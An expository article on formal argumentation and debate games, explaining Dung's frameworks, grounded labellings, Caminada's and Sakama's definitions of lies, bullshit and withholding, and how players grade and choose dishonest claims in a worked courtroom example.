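# Dishonest arguments in formal debate games: how they win and how opponents detect them

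## Arguments, attacks and kinds of dishonesty

A debate game is a formal model of a dispute. Two players take turns making arguments from private knowledge, and the player who makes the last unanswered argument wins. Each new argument must defeat the opponent's last one, but the player need not believe it, so he can win with an argument that his own knowledge contradicts. Logicians and computer scientists study how players win this way and how opponents can catch them. They rely on a theory of which arguments survive when many conflict, and on definitions of the ways a speaker can be dishonest.

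### Argumentation frameworks

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out to explain scientifically an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His example is a mock quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker blames the second's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising his own. The second replies that the first's government does not recognise his either, so neither can claim victory. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has had the last word.

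To represent such quarrels, Dung defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which argument attacks which. One can draw it as a directed graph, with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The quarrel has three nodes. The two complaints about recognition attack each other, and the charge of terrorism attacks the second speaker's complaint. The theory leaves out the contents of an argument, including its premises and evidence, as well as whether it is true and whether anyone believes it.

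Whether a position is defensible then depends only on the arrows. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if members of the set attack every argument that attacks it. A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it. Someone who holds an admissible position does not contradict themselves and has a reply to every objection in the graph. Dung calls an admissible set a complete extension if it also contains every argument that is acceptable with respect to it.

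### Labels and the grounded labelling

Later authors often work with labels instead of sets. Each argument gets exactly one label: in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. A labelling is complete if it obeys these rules:

- If an argument is in, every argument that attacks it is out.
- If an argument is out, at least one argument that attacks it is in.
- If an argument is undecided, none of its attackers is in, and at least one of them is not out.

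Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* describes a complete labelling as a reasonable position to take when information is imperfect and conflicting. The third label, undecided, is necessary because some arguments can be neither in nor out. Wu and Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments*, give the example of an argument whose only attacker is itself. If it were in, its attacker would have to be out, so the argument would be both in and out. If it were out, it would need an attacker that is in, which leads to the same contradiction. It can only be undecided, and they compare it to the liar paradox.

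A framework may have several complete labellings. The grounded labelling is the one with the fewest arguments labelled in, and every framework has exactly one. Dung defined it using a function that takes a set of arguments and returns every argument acceptable with respect to that set. In a finite framework, one can find the arguments labelled in by starting from the empty set and applying the function until the set stops changing. Lecture slides from the ICCL Summer School's *Introduction to Formal Argumentation* (2016) show how to do this by hand, by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, deleting those arguments and everything they attack, and repeating on what remains.

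Take five arguments. A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks D, and D and E attack each other.

| Round | Nothing left attacks it, so it is in | It attacks this argument, which is out | Still without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C, D, E |
| 2 | C | D | E |
| 3 | E | none | none |

The grounded labelling is therefore A in, B out, C in, D out, E in. D and E attack each other, but C also attacks D, and C is in, so D is out. All of E's attackers are then out, so E is in. Applying Dung's function repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives the same result, producing {A}, then {A, C}, then {A, C, E}, where it stops. The rules leave no choice at any node, so this framework has no other complete labelling.

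If A is deleted, nothing attacks B, so B is in and C is out. C no longer counts against D, but D and E still attack each other, and nothing breaks the tie. This leaves two admissible positions, one accepting B and D and the other accepting B and E, which can't be combined. A third complete labelling, the grounded one, leaves both D and E undecided. Dung also uses the standard example of such a tie, the Nixon diamond, in which Nixon is a Republican and so not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and so a pacifist. A bold reasoner may accept either conclusion, while a sceptical one accepts neither.

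A rule for choosing among such positions is called a semantics, and there are many. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, covers Dung's own semantics as well as semi-stable, ideal, eager, stage and other variants. The grounded labelling is attractive to anyone who must judge a dispute, because every framework has exactly one.

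### Why a conclusion can fall

When A is restored, C changes from out to in, D from undecided to out, and E from undecided to in, although the attack between D and E is unchanged. Dung's example of a quarrel follows the same pattern. With only the two complaints about recognition, both are undecided in the grounded labelling. When the charge of terrorism is added, that charge is in, the second speaker's complaint is out, and the first speaker's is in.

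Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, but in nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can make a conclusion no longer follow. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, then drop that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

Caminada saw that a speaker can therefore plant a false belief without saying anything false, by choosing which arguments to reveal. In a classical setting, holding back a premise only keeps the hearer from drawing some conclusions, whereas holding back the word "penguin" leads him to draw a wrong one. In the five-node example, a player who knows A and doesn't reveal it leaves his opponent believing that B stands and with no grounds for accepting E, three steps further along.

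### Lies, bullshit and withholding

Caminada separates three classes of dishonesty: lies, bullshit and deception. A lie, in his simplest definition, is a statement that the speaker knows to be untrue. For bullshit he follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for talk unconnected to a concern with truth. The bullshitter states p without knowing whether p is true. Deception is giving correct information chosen so that the hearer will probably draw an incorrect inference. For example, someone who wants a friend to visit for the weekend truthfully tells him that the newspaper predicts good weather, but knows that the newspaper's forecasts are notoriously unreliable and that the better television forecast is for rain.

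He then restates this in terms of arguments, with an example about a bank. Alex believes that Hortis Bank is close to bankruptcy because of its mortgage-backed securities. Bob has the same argument, but he also knows an argument against it (the state will save Hortis because the finance minister promised to) and an argument against that one (not even the state has the means). On Bob's graph, the arguments about bankruptcy and the state's means are in, and the rescue argument is out.

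If Bob says that one should reject the bankruptcy argument, he is lying, because his own framework supports it. If instead he tells Alex only about the minister's promise, Alex adds an attacker to his graph, has no answer to it, and changes his mind, so Bob has deceived him by selection. In a debate game, a player does this by putting forward an argument while hiding an argument he knows that attacks it. "Withholding" is a plainer name, since it describes what the player does whether or not the other player is deceived.

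In this version, bullshit is a matter of degree. Alex and Bob both say that Hortis is near bankruptcy, but Alex's claim is closer to bullshit because Alex has never heard the rescue argument and could not answer it. Caminada defines knowledge here as the ability to defend a position against criticism, because nobody can check the truth directly on questions such as how long oil supplies will last. A third person, Charles, knows of the promise but not that the state has no money, so he wrongly rejects the bankruptcy argument. Caminada accepts the awkward result that Charles still counts as more knowledgeable about that argument than Alex.

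Different motives also favour different classes of dishonesty. An adviser who earns commission gains from steering clients towards particular products, which favours deception or lies. An adviser who charges by the hour has no stake in what clients buy but needs to look like an expert, which favours bullshit. How much an adviser can get away with depends on what the client already knows. Caminada mentions a magazine that opened an article with a "Chinese saying" that does not exist. Western readers commonly believe that it does, so the error carried little risk, whereas the magazine would not have dared to invent an English saying.

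Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, rebuilt these ideas in a logic with separate operators for what an agent believes, what he intends and what he communicates to whom. In their main definition, agent a lies to agent b about p exactly when a tells b that p, a believes that p is false, and a intends b to believe p. They define the other kinds from the same parts:

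| Kind | What the speaker says | What he believes | What he wants of the hearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | p | p is false | to believe p |
| Bullshit | p | neither p nor its negation | nothing definite; in the intentional variety, to believe p |
| Withholding information | nothing to the effect that p | p is true | not to believe p |
| Half-truth | p, but not that q is false | p is true and q is false | to believe p and infer q |

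Caminada had earlier called the half-truth "deception". Sakama and colleagues use that word only when the dishonest act produces the belief the speaker wanted. They also prove that anyone who lies about p withholds the negation of p, that anyone who tells a half-truth withholds the fact that the inference is wrong, and that no one can lie and bullshit about the same statement at once.

They also rank the kinds of dishonesty, advising an agent never to lie if bullshit will achieve his objective, never to do either if withholding information will, and to prefer a half-truth to all three. If agents follow this advice, a listener who catches someone in a half-truth may still trust him not to lie, while a proven liar loses all trust. But the advice rests partly on morals and partly on the lighter punishment for smaller offences, so a player who expects no punishment has little reason to follow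 it.

The categories are less distinct when applied to arguments than the table suggests. If Bob reports only that the minister made a promise, he is telling a half-truth, because he believes what he says. He lies if he argues that the state will save Hortis because the minister promised, since he disbelieves that conclusion. A speaker may believe an argument's reasons without believing its conclusion, or the reverse, so Sakama's own debate game grades claims by both reasons and conclusion.

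### False statements and disbelieved ones

The two accounts of lying differ on whether a lie must be a false statement, which matters for detection. Caminada's first definition requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, and in the logic he uses, whatever is known is true, so every lie is false. For Sakama and colleagues, a speaker lies if he asserts what he believes to be false, even if it is actually true.

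In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) tests formal definitions against the philosophical literature and reports that most philosophers define lying by what the speaker believes. In his example, an estate agent tells a customer that a flat has recently been renovated. The agent is not lying, because he sincerely believes this, although it is false. Heidenreich faults Caminada's definition for leaving out the hearer and the intent to deceive, and finds that the definition by Sakama and his co-authors meets all of his conditions. Oddly, he transcribes Caminada's formula with belief in place of knowledge, so his comparison omits the difference between the two definitions on truth.

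For arguments, Caminada also measures a lie against the speaker's own framework. Suppose Charles and Bob both say that the bankruptcy argument should be rejected. Charles is honest, because the rescue argument stands on his graph. Bob is lying, because he knows why the rescue will fail. The claim is equally right or wrong about the bank whichever of them makes it. An opponent who shows that a claim is false has therefore not shown that it was dishonest, and a claim that survives every check may still be one its speaker rejects.

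Alex has only one argument and nothing against it, so he believes his claim and is sincere by the definitions of Sakama and colleagues. Despite this belief, he is something of a bullshitter by Caminada's measure, because he has not looked for objections.

### The assumption of honest players

Debate games grew out of formal models of legal dispute, persuasion and negotiation, and most of those models assumed honest players. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe had sorted dialogues into six basic types, including persuasion, in which one party tries to bring the other to a view he does not yet hold, and negotiation, in which the parties bargain over something scarce. Speakers have reasons to distort the truth in both. But Sakama and colleagues point out that agents using the communication language Arcol could make only sincere statements and could assume that others were sincere,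 so the language could not be used for any kind of negotiation.

In *When is it okay to lie?*, Sklar, Parsons and Davies explain why agents in Parsons's earlier dialogue systems could assert only what, as far as they knew, was true. Any agent could contest an assertion and refuse to accept it until the speaker proved it to the challenger's satisfaction, and the restriction was the simplest way to guarantee that the speaker could always answer. To allow lies while keeping the right to challenge them, Sklar and colleagues gave each agent a second store of propositions, which it does not believe but can use to defend a lie. The agent keeps a separate store for each listener to remember what it has told to whom.

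Defending a lie is risky. One challenge may force the liar to make more false statements, any of which may later contradict something true that he needs to say. If he has told one listener p and another the opposite, the two may compare what he told them.

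## Setting up and playing a debate game

In *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, Sakama (2012) dropped the assumption that players are honest. In his game, either player may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. Each player starts with their own argumentation framework and revises it as they hear the other player's arguments.

In that version, as in Dung's theory, an argument is a node with no contents, so one cannot see what it assumes or concludes. Sakama's *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (2013) rebuilt the game with arguments that have contents. Each player's knowledge is a logic program, a list of if-then rules from which one can work out which arguments attack each other. The definitions come from Sakama's slides for a talk in Kiel in September 2013.

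### Rules with "not"

Sakama's main example is a criminal trial. The prosecutor holds this rule:

guilty ← suspect, motive

The conclusion is on the left of the arrow and the conditions are on the right, so the rule means that someone is guilty if he is a suspect and had a motive. A rule without conditions is a fact, and the prosecutor holds the facts "suspect" and "motive". The defence lawyer holds a different rule:

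¬guilty ← suspect, not evidence

This rule has two kinds of negation. To conclude ¬guilty (the suspect is not guilty), a player needs a rule or fact that yields it. The word "not" is weaker, because the lawyer may assume "not evidence" without proof as long as she has nothing that establishes evidence. If evidence turns up, she loses her ground for ¬guilty, so her reasoning is nonmonotonic.

To work out what someone with such rules believes, logic programmers look for an answer set, a set of statements that the rules reproduce exactly:

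1. Guess a set of statements.
2. Cross out every rule that has a condition "not L" where L is in the guess.
3. Remove the "not" conditions from the rules that are left, and derive everything that follows from those rules.
4. If the result equals the guess, the guess is an answer set.

With the lawyer's rule and the fact "suspect", one can guess the answer set {suspect, ¬guilty}. The guess does not contain "evidence", so the rule stays and loses its "not" condition. The rule then derives ¬guilty from "suspect", and the result equals the guess, so the guess is an answer set. If one adds the fact "evidence", the only answer set is {suspect, evidence}, and ¬guilty no longer follows.

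Some programs have more than one answer set. The program made up of the rules p ← not q and q ← not p has the answer sets {p} and {q}, much as the Nixon diamond allows two positions. Sakama requires each player to start with a consistent program, meaning one that has an answer set without a contradiction.

### Undercutting, rebutting and defeat

An argument is a chain of rules in which each ordinary condition of a rule must be supplied by a later rule. Conditions with "not" need no support and are the argument's assumptions. Every statement on the left of an arrow counts as a conclusion of the argument, including intermediate steps and starting facts, and an opponent may attack any of them. Players may use only arguments that are both minimal, meaning they contain no shorter argument for the same conclusion, and coherent, meaning they do not attack themselves.

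One of Sakama's small programs shows how this works. It has the rules p ← q, ¬p ← not q and r ← s, and the fact q. To give the letters a meaning, let p be "the shop is open" and q "it is a weekday". The player can then build these arguments:

- The shop is open because it is a weekday (p ← q, with the fact q).
- The shop is closed because nothing establishes that it is a weekday (¬p ← not q).
- It is a weekday (the fact q alone).

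He has no argument for r, because nothing in the program supplies s.

An argument undercuts another if it concludes something that the other assumes is missing. For example, if an argument that the shop is closed assumes that the fact "it is a weekday" is missing, that fact alone undercuts it. An argument rebuts another if one of its conclusions is the opposite of one of the other's, such as "open" and "closed".

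Undercutting is a stronger attack than rebutting. An argument defeats any argument it undercuts. It also defeats any argument it only rebuts, unless that argument undercuts it. The arguments for "open" and "closed" rebut each other, but the argument for "open" also has q among its conclusions and so undercuts the argument for "closed". The argument for "open" therefore defeats the argument for "closed", but not vice versa. When two arguments rebut each other and neither undercuts the other, each defeats the other.

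This player knows that it is a weekday, and the only answer set of his program is {p, q}, so he believes that the shop is open. He can still build the argument that it is closed, because Sakama's definition requires a chain of rules that the player holds but sets no condition on the assumptions. A player can therefore build an argument on an assumption he knows to be wrong.

### What a player keeps and what he gives up

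Each player has two stores of rules, P and O. P contains his own rules, and O, which starts empty, contains the rules he has heard from his opponent. When he hears an argument, he adds all its rules to O, whether or not he agrees with them. He also deletes a rule from P if the new argument undercuts that rule and he cannot defeat the new argument with any argument built from P, O and the new rules.

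In Sakama's example of a revision, a player starts with two rules and a fact. Suppose he is on his way to a football match:

- p ← not q: the match will go ahead, unless something establishes that the pitch is flooded.
- ¬t ← not s: the trains are not late, unless something establishes that there is a strike.
- r: the ground staff have drained the pitch.

The player's opponent first argues q ← not r, meaning that the pitch is flooded unless something establishes that the staff have drained it. This argument concludes q, so it undercuts the player's rule about the match. But the player holds the fact r, which undercuts the opponent's argument, so he keeps his rule and only records q ← not r in O.

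The opponent then states s, that there is a strike. This undercuts the rule about the trains, and the player has nothing that defeats s, so he deletes ¬t ← not s from P. He is left with p ← not q and r in P, and with q ← not r and s in O. He has lost his reason for thinking that the trains are not late, but he does not now believe that they are late.

The deletion is needed because Sakama lets a player combine P with any part of O when he tests what the player believes. Although s in O blocks the rule about the trains, a player who kept the rule could leave out the strike and still conclude that the trains were not late.

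Keeping O separate also lets a player remember what the opponent argued without accepting it. In the trial, the defence lawyer hears the prosecutor argue that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive. If she merged the prosecutor's rules with her own, she could derive both guilty and ¬guilty, and she would have no consistent answer set.

An argument can undercut only a rule that contains "not", so a player never gives up a fact or a rule without "not", such as guilty ← suspect, motive. If his opponent states the opposite of a fact he holds, the two statements rebut each other, and he keeps both in his stores.

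### Claims and counter-claims

The first player opens by claiming in(X), which means that argument X holds. Every later claim has two parts, out(X) and in(Y), which together mean that X, the argument the opponent has just put forward, does not hold because Y does. Y must defeat X. A player may build Y from his own rules and any rules he has heard, so he can use his opponent's premises against him.

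A player must answer the latest argument and cannot return to an earlier one. The game ends when a player has no counter-claim to make, and the other player wins. On the slides, this last rule appears only in the trial example, not in the general definition.

A player can find a counter-claim by reasoning backwards from an argument he wants to use. *Abduction in Argumentation Frameworks and its Use in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2013) treats this as abduction, the search for conditions that would explain a given conclusion. If the argument does not stand in the player's own framework, he looks for conditions under which it would. The same search can produce a dishonest claim if he uses the argument even though those conditions do not hold.

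### The courtroom example

The two sides start with this knowledge:

| | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | guilty ← suspect, motive | ¬guilty ← suspect, not evidence |
| | evidence ← witness, not ¬credible | ¬credible ← witness, dark |
| Facts | suspect, motive, witness | suspect, dark |

The prosecutor's second rule is that a witness provides evidence unless something establishes that the witness is not credible. The lawyer's second rule is that a witness is not credible if it was dark. The lawyer does not know at the start that there is a witness, so she cannot yet use her second rule.

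The prosecutor opens by arguing that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive for the crime. The lawyer records the new rule and the fact "motive" in O. The argument doesn't undercut any of her rules, so she deletes none.

She answers that the suspect is not guilty because there is no evidence. Her argument and the prosecutor's rebut each other, and neither undercuts the other, so each defeats the other. This is enough to make her counter-claim a legal move in the game.

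The prosecutor replies that an eyewitness saw the suspect on the night of the crime. His argument has the conclusion "evidence", which the lawyer had assumed to be missing, so it undercuts her argument. Her argument does not attack his. If she had nothing that defeated the eyewitness argument, she would have to delete her rule about evidence.

But by mentioning the witness, the prosecutor has supplied the condition that her other rule lacked. She combines "witness" from O with her own fact "dark" to argue that the testimony is not credible because it was dark. This undercuts the prosecutor's argument, which assumed that nothing counted against the witness.

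The lawyer's argument contains no "not", so nobody can undercut it. The prosecutor could answer only by rebutting one of its conclusions: that the witness lacks credibility, that there was a witness, or that it was dark. He has no argument against any of them, so he has to delete his rule about evidence. He can make no counter-claim, and the defence wins.

The lawyer wins the game, but the arguments do not settle the question of guilt. One can draw the four arguments as a framework, with an arrow for each defeat, and compute the grounded labelling. Nothing attacks the darkness argument, so it is in, and the eyewitness argument is out. The motive argument and the no-evidence argument are left attacking each other, so both are undecided. The lawyer wins because she spoke last, even though the prosecutor's opening argument has the same status as her reply to it. In a real trial, where the prosecution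 must prove guilt, an undecided charge would also lead to an acquittal, but the game has no burden of proof.

### The prosecutor's last claim

Sakama then gives the prosecutor some more knowledge, namely the facts "light" and "broken" and this rule:

¬dark ← light, not broken

The prosecutor now replies that it was not dark, since a light at the victim's apartment was shining on the suspect when the witness saw him. The argument uses the rule and the fact "light", and it assumes "not broken". Its conclusion ¬dark rebuts the lawyer's "dark". Her argument does not conclude "broken", so it does not undercut his, and his argument defeats hers. The rules allow his argument as a counter-claim.

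The prosecutor knows the light was broken. That fact blocks the rule, so ¬dark is in no answer set of his program, no matter which of the lawyer's statements he adds to it. Sakama concludes that the prosecutor does not believe his own claim. Under Sakama's definitions, the claim is "incorrect", which is one grade less serious than "false". The prosecutor is also withholding information, since he hides a fact that undercuts his argument.

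The game allows a player to make an argument whose assumptions he does not believe, because the definition of an argument does not require belief. The argument must defeat the last one, and he can build it because he holds the rules it uses. He wins if his opponent does not answer it. Sakama considers belief only afterwards, to describe what a player has done.

The light argument even affects what the prosecutor gives up. Without it, he had to delete his rule about evidence, because nothing he held defeated the darkness argument. The light argument does defeat it, so under the revision rule he keeps the evidence rule he ought to have dropped, even though he knows the light argument is bad.

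### Who wins after the last claim

On the slides, the example stops after the light argument, with no winner. The lawyer cannot undercut this argument because she does not know that the light was broken. But she still holds the fact "dark", which she can never lose under the revision rule and which rebuts the prosecutor's ¬dark. The light argument does not undercut a bare fact, so by the definition of defeat she may answer with "dark" alone. The prosecutor's light argument also rebuts "dark", and he may reply with it again.

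The definition on the slides contains no rule about repetition, and the outcome depends on which one the players adopt:

| Rule about repetition | What the lawyer can answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Dark", as often as she likes | The prosecutor repeats the light argument each time, and the game never ends |
| Neither player may use the same argument twice | "Dark" alone, which she has so far used only as part of a longer argument | The prosecutor has no other argument for ¬dark, and the defence wins |
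| Neither player may repeat a conclusion | Nothing, because she has already claimed that it was dark | The prosecutor wins |

If the rules ban only one player from reusing arguments, that player loses. Under such a ban, the prosecutor could not play the light argument again, while the lawyer would run out of ways to insist that it was dark.

The same difficulty arises at the start of the trial. The motive argument and the no-evidence argument defeat each other, so unless the rules ban repetition, the two sides could alternate between them forever and never reach the witness. For this reason, designers of argument games commonly forbid one or both players to repeat moves. Sakama presents dishonest claims as a tactic to win, and the light argument is such a tactic only if the lawyer can't return to saying that it was dark. He probably had such a ban in mind, but a ban on using the same argument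 twice would not be strict enough to give the prosecutor the win.

With a strict ban, the prosecutor wins only because the lawyer made her assertion first. Both sides have made a bare assertion about whether it was dark, and each assertion defeats the other. If the lawyer had known that the light was broken, the order would not have mattered. She could have stated "broken", which undercuts the light argument, and the prosecutor could not have replied, because he has no argument that the light was working.

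### Games that judge the whole exchange

In Sakama's game, each move has to defeat only the argument before it. Other games are stricter. In *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020), a proponent and an opponent take turns adding arguments to a framework that both can see. After each move, the framework as a whole must produce the outcome that the player who just moved wants. A player who cannot achieve this loses.

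Suppose the prosecutor and the lawyer played the trial that way. The prosecutor wants the grounded labelling to accept the motive argument, and the lawyer wants it not to.

| Argument added | Player | Motive argument in the grounded labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Prosecutor | in |
| No evidence | Defence lawyer | undecided |
| Eyewitness | Prosecutor | in |
| Darkness | Defence lawyer | undecided |
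| Light | Prosecutor | undecided |

Up to the darkness argument, every move gives the player who makes it the result he or she wants, but the light argument does not. The light and darkness arguments attack each other, so every argument in the framework now has an attacker and the grounded labelling leaves them all undecided. The prosecutor needed the motive argument to be labelled in, so he loses. To win, he would need an argument that defeats the darkness argument without being attacked by it.

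The rule about repetition no longer matters either, because saying "dark" again adds nothing to the framework. This makes the game harder to win with a bare contradiction, but not with every dishonest argument. A player still needs an available argument, but he does not have to believe it. If the prosecutor had an argument he disbelieved that undercut one of the lawyer's, and she could not attack it, he could win with it in either game.

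How much a player can hide also depends on what both sides know from the start. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) describes a game in which both players know all the facts, and only some of the rules are private. When a player puts forward an argument, its rules become common knowledge. A player who passes concedes defeat. In such a game, the prosecutor could not hide the broken light, because the lawyer would know that fact from the start, but he could still keep quiet about a private rule that counted against him.

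## Grading claims and choosing a dishonest one

The prosecutor did not believe that it was light when the witness saw the suspect, but a player can also be dishonest in milder ways. He may believe a conclusion but give a reason for it that he knows to be bad, or he may claim a conclusion that he regards as only one of two possibilities. Sakama grades each claim by comparing it with what the speaker knows. From most to least truthful, the grades are credible, misleading, incredible, incorrect and false. A player is honest if all his claims in a game are credible, and dishonest otherwise.

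### The five grades

A judge grades an argument by starting with P, the speaker's own rules. She may add some, all or none of O, the rules he has heard from his opponent, as long as the combined program is consistent. She then computes the program's answer sets and looks in them for the argument's conclusions, which include its intermediate steps and starting facts.

- A claim is credible if, for at least one selection, every answer set contains all the conclusions, and the argument's assumptions hold there too, so that the conclusions follow from the reasons given.
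- It is misleading if, for at least one selection, every answer set contains all the conclusions, but they do not follow from the reasons given, because an assumption fails.
- It is incredible if some answer sets contain all the conclusions and others do not.
- It is incorrect if no answer set contains all the conclusions, whatever the selection, but for at least one selection the conclusions do not contradict some answer set.
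- It is false if the conclusions contradict every answer set, whatever the selection.

Sakama illustrates each grade with a tiny program. The player claims p by the rule p ← not q in the first four programs and by the rule p ← not ¬q in the last.

| Grade | What the player holds | Answer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | p ← not q | {p} |
| Misleading | p ← not q; p ← q; q | {p, q} |
| Incredible | p ← not q; q ← not p | {p} and {q} |
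| Incorrect | p ← not q; q | {q} |
| False | p ← not ¬q; ¬p; ¬q | {¬p, ¬q} |

Let p be "the clinic is open" and q "today is a holiday". In each of the first four cases, the player says that the clinic is open because nothing establishes that today is a holiday. In the credible case, he has no information about holidays, so he believes both the conclusion and the reason.

In the misleading case, he knows that today is a holiday and that the clinic also opens on holidays. He believes the clinic is open, but he gives a reason he doesn't accept.

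In the incredible case, the player believes that the clinic is open unless today is a holiday, and that today is a holiday unless the clinic is open. His rules support two views of the day, and the claim that the clinic is open fits only one of them. In the incorrect case, he knows that today is a holiday but has no rule about whether the clinic opens on holidays, so he has no grounds for saying that it is open or that it is closed.

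For the false case, let q be "a doctor is on duty". The player knows that no doctor is on duty and that the clinic is closed, yet he claims it is open on the grounds that nothing establishes that there is no doctor. Sakama's slide omits the fact ¬q from this program, but without it the rule would yield p, which contradicts ¬p, and the program would have no answer set.

An "incredible" claim here may be easy to believe, and a "false" claim may be true, because the judge compares it only with the speaker's knowledge. Under Sakama and colleagues' definitions, a false claim resembles a lie because the speaker believes the opposite. An incorrect claim is closer to bullshit because the speaker may believe neither the conclusion nor its negation. These comparisons are loose because the grades don't account for what the speaker wants the hearer to believe.

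The definition of "incredible" also becomes ambiguous once the opponent has spoken. Sakama requires the conclusions to be in some but not all answer sets "for any" selection of heard rules. Suppose a player holds the two rules of the incredible case, and his opponent has said that the clinic is closed. If the judge leaves that statement out, p is in one of two answer sets, but if she adds it, the only answer set is {q, ¬p}. If "any" means "every", the claim is no longer incredible, but it isn't incorrect or false either, because p is in one answer set when she leaves the statement out. A judge can avoid this by reading "any" as "at least one" and giving each claim the highest grade it qualifies for.

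### Grading the light argument

The prosecutor's last claim in the trial is incorrect because none of his answer sets contains "¬dark". It is not false, because its conclusions contradict nothing in the prosecutor's answer set if the judge adds none of the lawyer's rules. That answer set does not contain "dark". The claim would have been false if "dark" had been one of the prosecutor's own facts instead of something he had only heard from the lawyer. Every earlier claim is credible, so the lawyer is honest throughout and the prosecutor is honest until his last move.

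"Incorrect" seems a lenient grade for a man who knows that the light was broken. He gets it because the judge looks for contradictions between his beliefs and his conclusions, and "not broken" is only an assumption. Suppose he had written the same knowledge with one more step:

- It was not dark if the light was shining.
- The light was shining if there was a light, unless something establishes that it was broken.
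- A broken light does not shine.

"The light was shining" is now one of the argument's conclusions, and it contradicts what he believes, so the claim is false. The lawyer hears much the same story either way. Anyone who bases punishments on these grades would therefore have to control how players write their rules. Otherwise, players could move their worst falsehoods into assumptions.

### Players without "not"

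All five of Sakama's example programs contain "not", and he argues that dishonest claims exist only because the players reason nonmonotonically. He calls a player monotonic if none of the player's own rules contains "not". He states that every claim is credible in a game between two monotonic players.

The judge crosses out a rule only when one of its "not" conditions fails, so she crosses out nothing in a program without "not". If such a program is consistent, it has exactly one answer set, which contains everything that follows from the rules. An argument is a chain of those same rules and makes no assumptions that could fail, so all its conclusions are in the answer set.

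This depends on restricting players to rules they hold or have heard. Someone who swears he saw a red car when he saw no car is lying with a statement that contains no "not". Sakama's game doesn't allow this lie because players cannot invent facts. His result shows where dishonesty comes from when players must argue from real knowledge, and it does not extend to debates in which they can make things up.

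Borrowed premises cause another difficulty. Suppose an opponent argues that a football match will draw a crowd because it is sunny. The player believes it is not sunny, but he holds the rule that matches draw no crowd when it is sunny, since everyone goes to the beach. He combines this rule with the opponent's premise and replies that the match will not draw a crowd. His argument rebuts the opponent's, and neither player has used "not".

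By the definitions on Sakama's slides, the reply is false. Its conclusions include "it is sunny", which contradicts the player's only answer set, and the judge cannot add the opponent's premise without making the player's program inconsistent. Yet arguing from an opponent's premises is an ordinary way to debate, and few people would call it lying. The result holds if players borrow only premises consistent with their own beliefs. To allow the beach reply, a designer could grade each player only on the rules that player contributes.

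### The better-informed player

In his other result, Sakama states that an honest player wins if he knows strictly more than his opponent, meaning that he starts with all the opponent's rules and at least one more. Such a player therefore has no reason to be dishonest.

Caminada and Sakama, in *On the Issue of Argumentation and Informedness*, give the reasoning for a similar game played on argumentation frameworks. Each agent knows part of one large framework, and agents who know the same two arguments agree on whether one attacks the other. Suppose two agents disagree about an argument, and the first agent's framework contains the second's. The first agent has a winning strategy for defending his position, which is a plan that answers every possible objection within his own framework. The second agent can raise only objections that the first already knows, so this plan answers them all.

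The disagreement is essential, but Sakama's slides do not mention it. Suppose the opponent knows only that the shop is open, while the player also knows that it sells bread. If the opponent opens by claiming that the shop is open, the player agrees and has no argument against the claim, so he loses in one move despite knowing more.

The better-informed player also needs a view that he can defend without guessing. Suppose he knows these four rules:

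- Someone will answer the office phone, unless something establishes that the office is empty.
- The office is empty, unless something establishes that Anna or Ben is there.
- Anna is there, unless something establishes that Ben is.
- Ben is there, unless something establishes that Anna is.

The rules have two answer sets, one with Anna in the office and one with Ben. Both contain the conclusion that someone will answer the phone, so the player believes it and can claim it honestly. The opponent knows only the second rule and replies that the office is empty because nothing establishes that Anna or Ben is there.

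The player is sure that this is wrong, but he doesn't know who is in the office. To defeat the reply, he must argue either that Anna is there or that Ben is. Each conclusion is in only one of his answer sets, so both claims are incredible. If he stays honest, he has no counter-claim and loses. If he says that Anna is there because nothing establishes that Ben is, the opponent has no answer and the player wins. A player can therefore know strictly more than his opponent and still need a dishonest claim to win.

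The example depends on a difference between two ways of deciding what a player believes. Under Sakama's grades, a player believes whatever is in all his answer sets, even if he supports it differently in each. On the corresponding graph, the arguments for Anna and Ben attack each other, and both attack the claim that the office is empty, which attacks the claim about the phone. The grounded labelling leaves all four undecided. A player who accepted only what the grounded labelling accepts would not have made the claim about the phone, so the example doesn't undermine Caminada and Sakama's reasoning for that labelling.

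Even with these conditions added, the result covers few real disputes. Caminada and Sakama point out that if every agent has made some observation that nobody else has made, no agent's framework contains another's. In one of their examples, two agents both know arguments A, B and C, where C attacks B and B attacks A. The second agent also knows D, which attacks C, so he rejects A. In their illustration, D is the argument that Barack Obama was not born in the United States because Bill O'Reilly said so on Fox News. The first agent has never heard D, but he knows from studies that the source is unreliable. Neither agent knows strictly more than the other, but the first wins because he can answer D as soon as the second puts it forward.

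### The recommended order

According to Sakama, a player has an incentive to be dishonest when he cannot build an honest counter-claim. Sakama ranks claims from best to worst as credible, incredible, incorrect and false, so the player should make the highest-ranked dishonest claim he can. Incredible claims rank above incorrect ones because the speaker believes the conclusion in at least one of his answer sets. Incorrect claims rank above false ones because their conclusions are at least consistent with the speaker's beliefs. Sakama leaves out misleading claims because he considers them useless.

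A program that plays the game could follow this order by listing every argument it can build that defeats the opponent's last one, grading them all, and playing one with the highest grade. The grading takes some computation, since the number of selections to try can double with every new rule the program receives.

Both of Sakama's reasons concern how far the speaker departs from his beliefs, not how likely he is to win. In the game, a false claim that defeats the last argument works as well as a credible one, because the game doesn't penalize low grades. The order suits a player who wants to win with as little dishonesty as possible, as does the earlier advice to avoid lying when bullshit will do.

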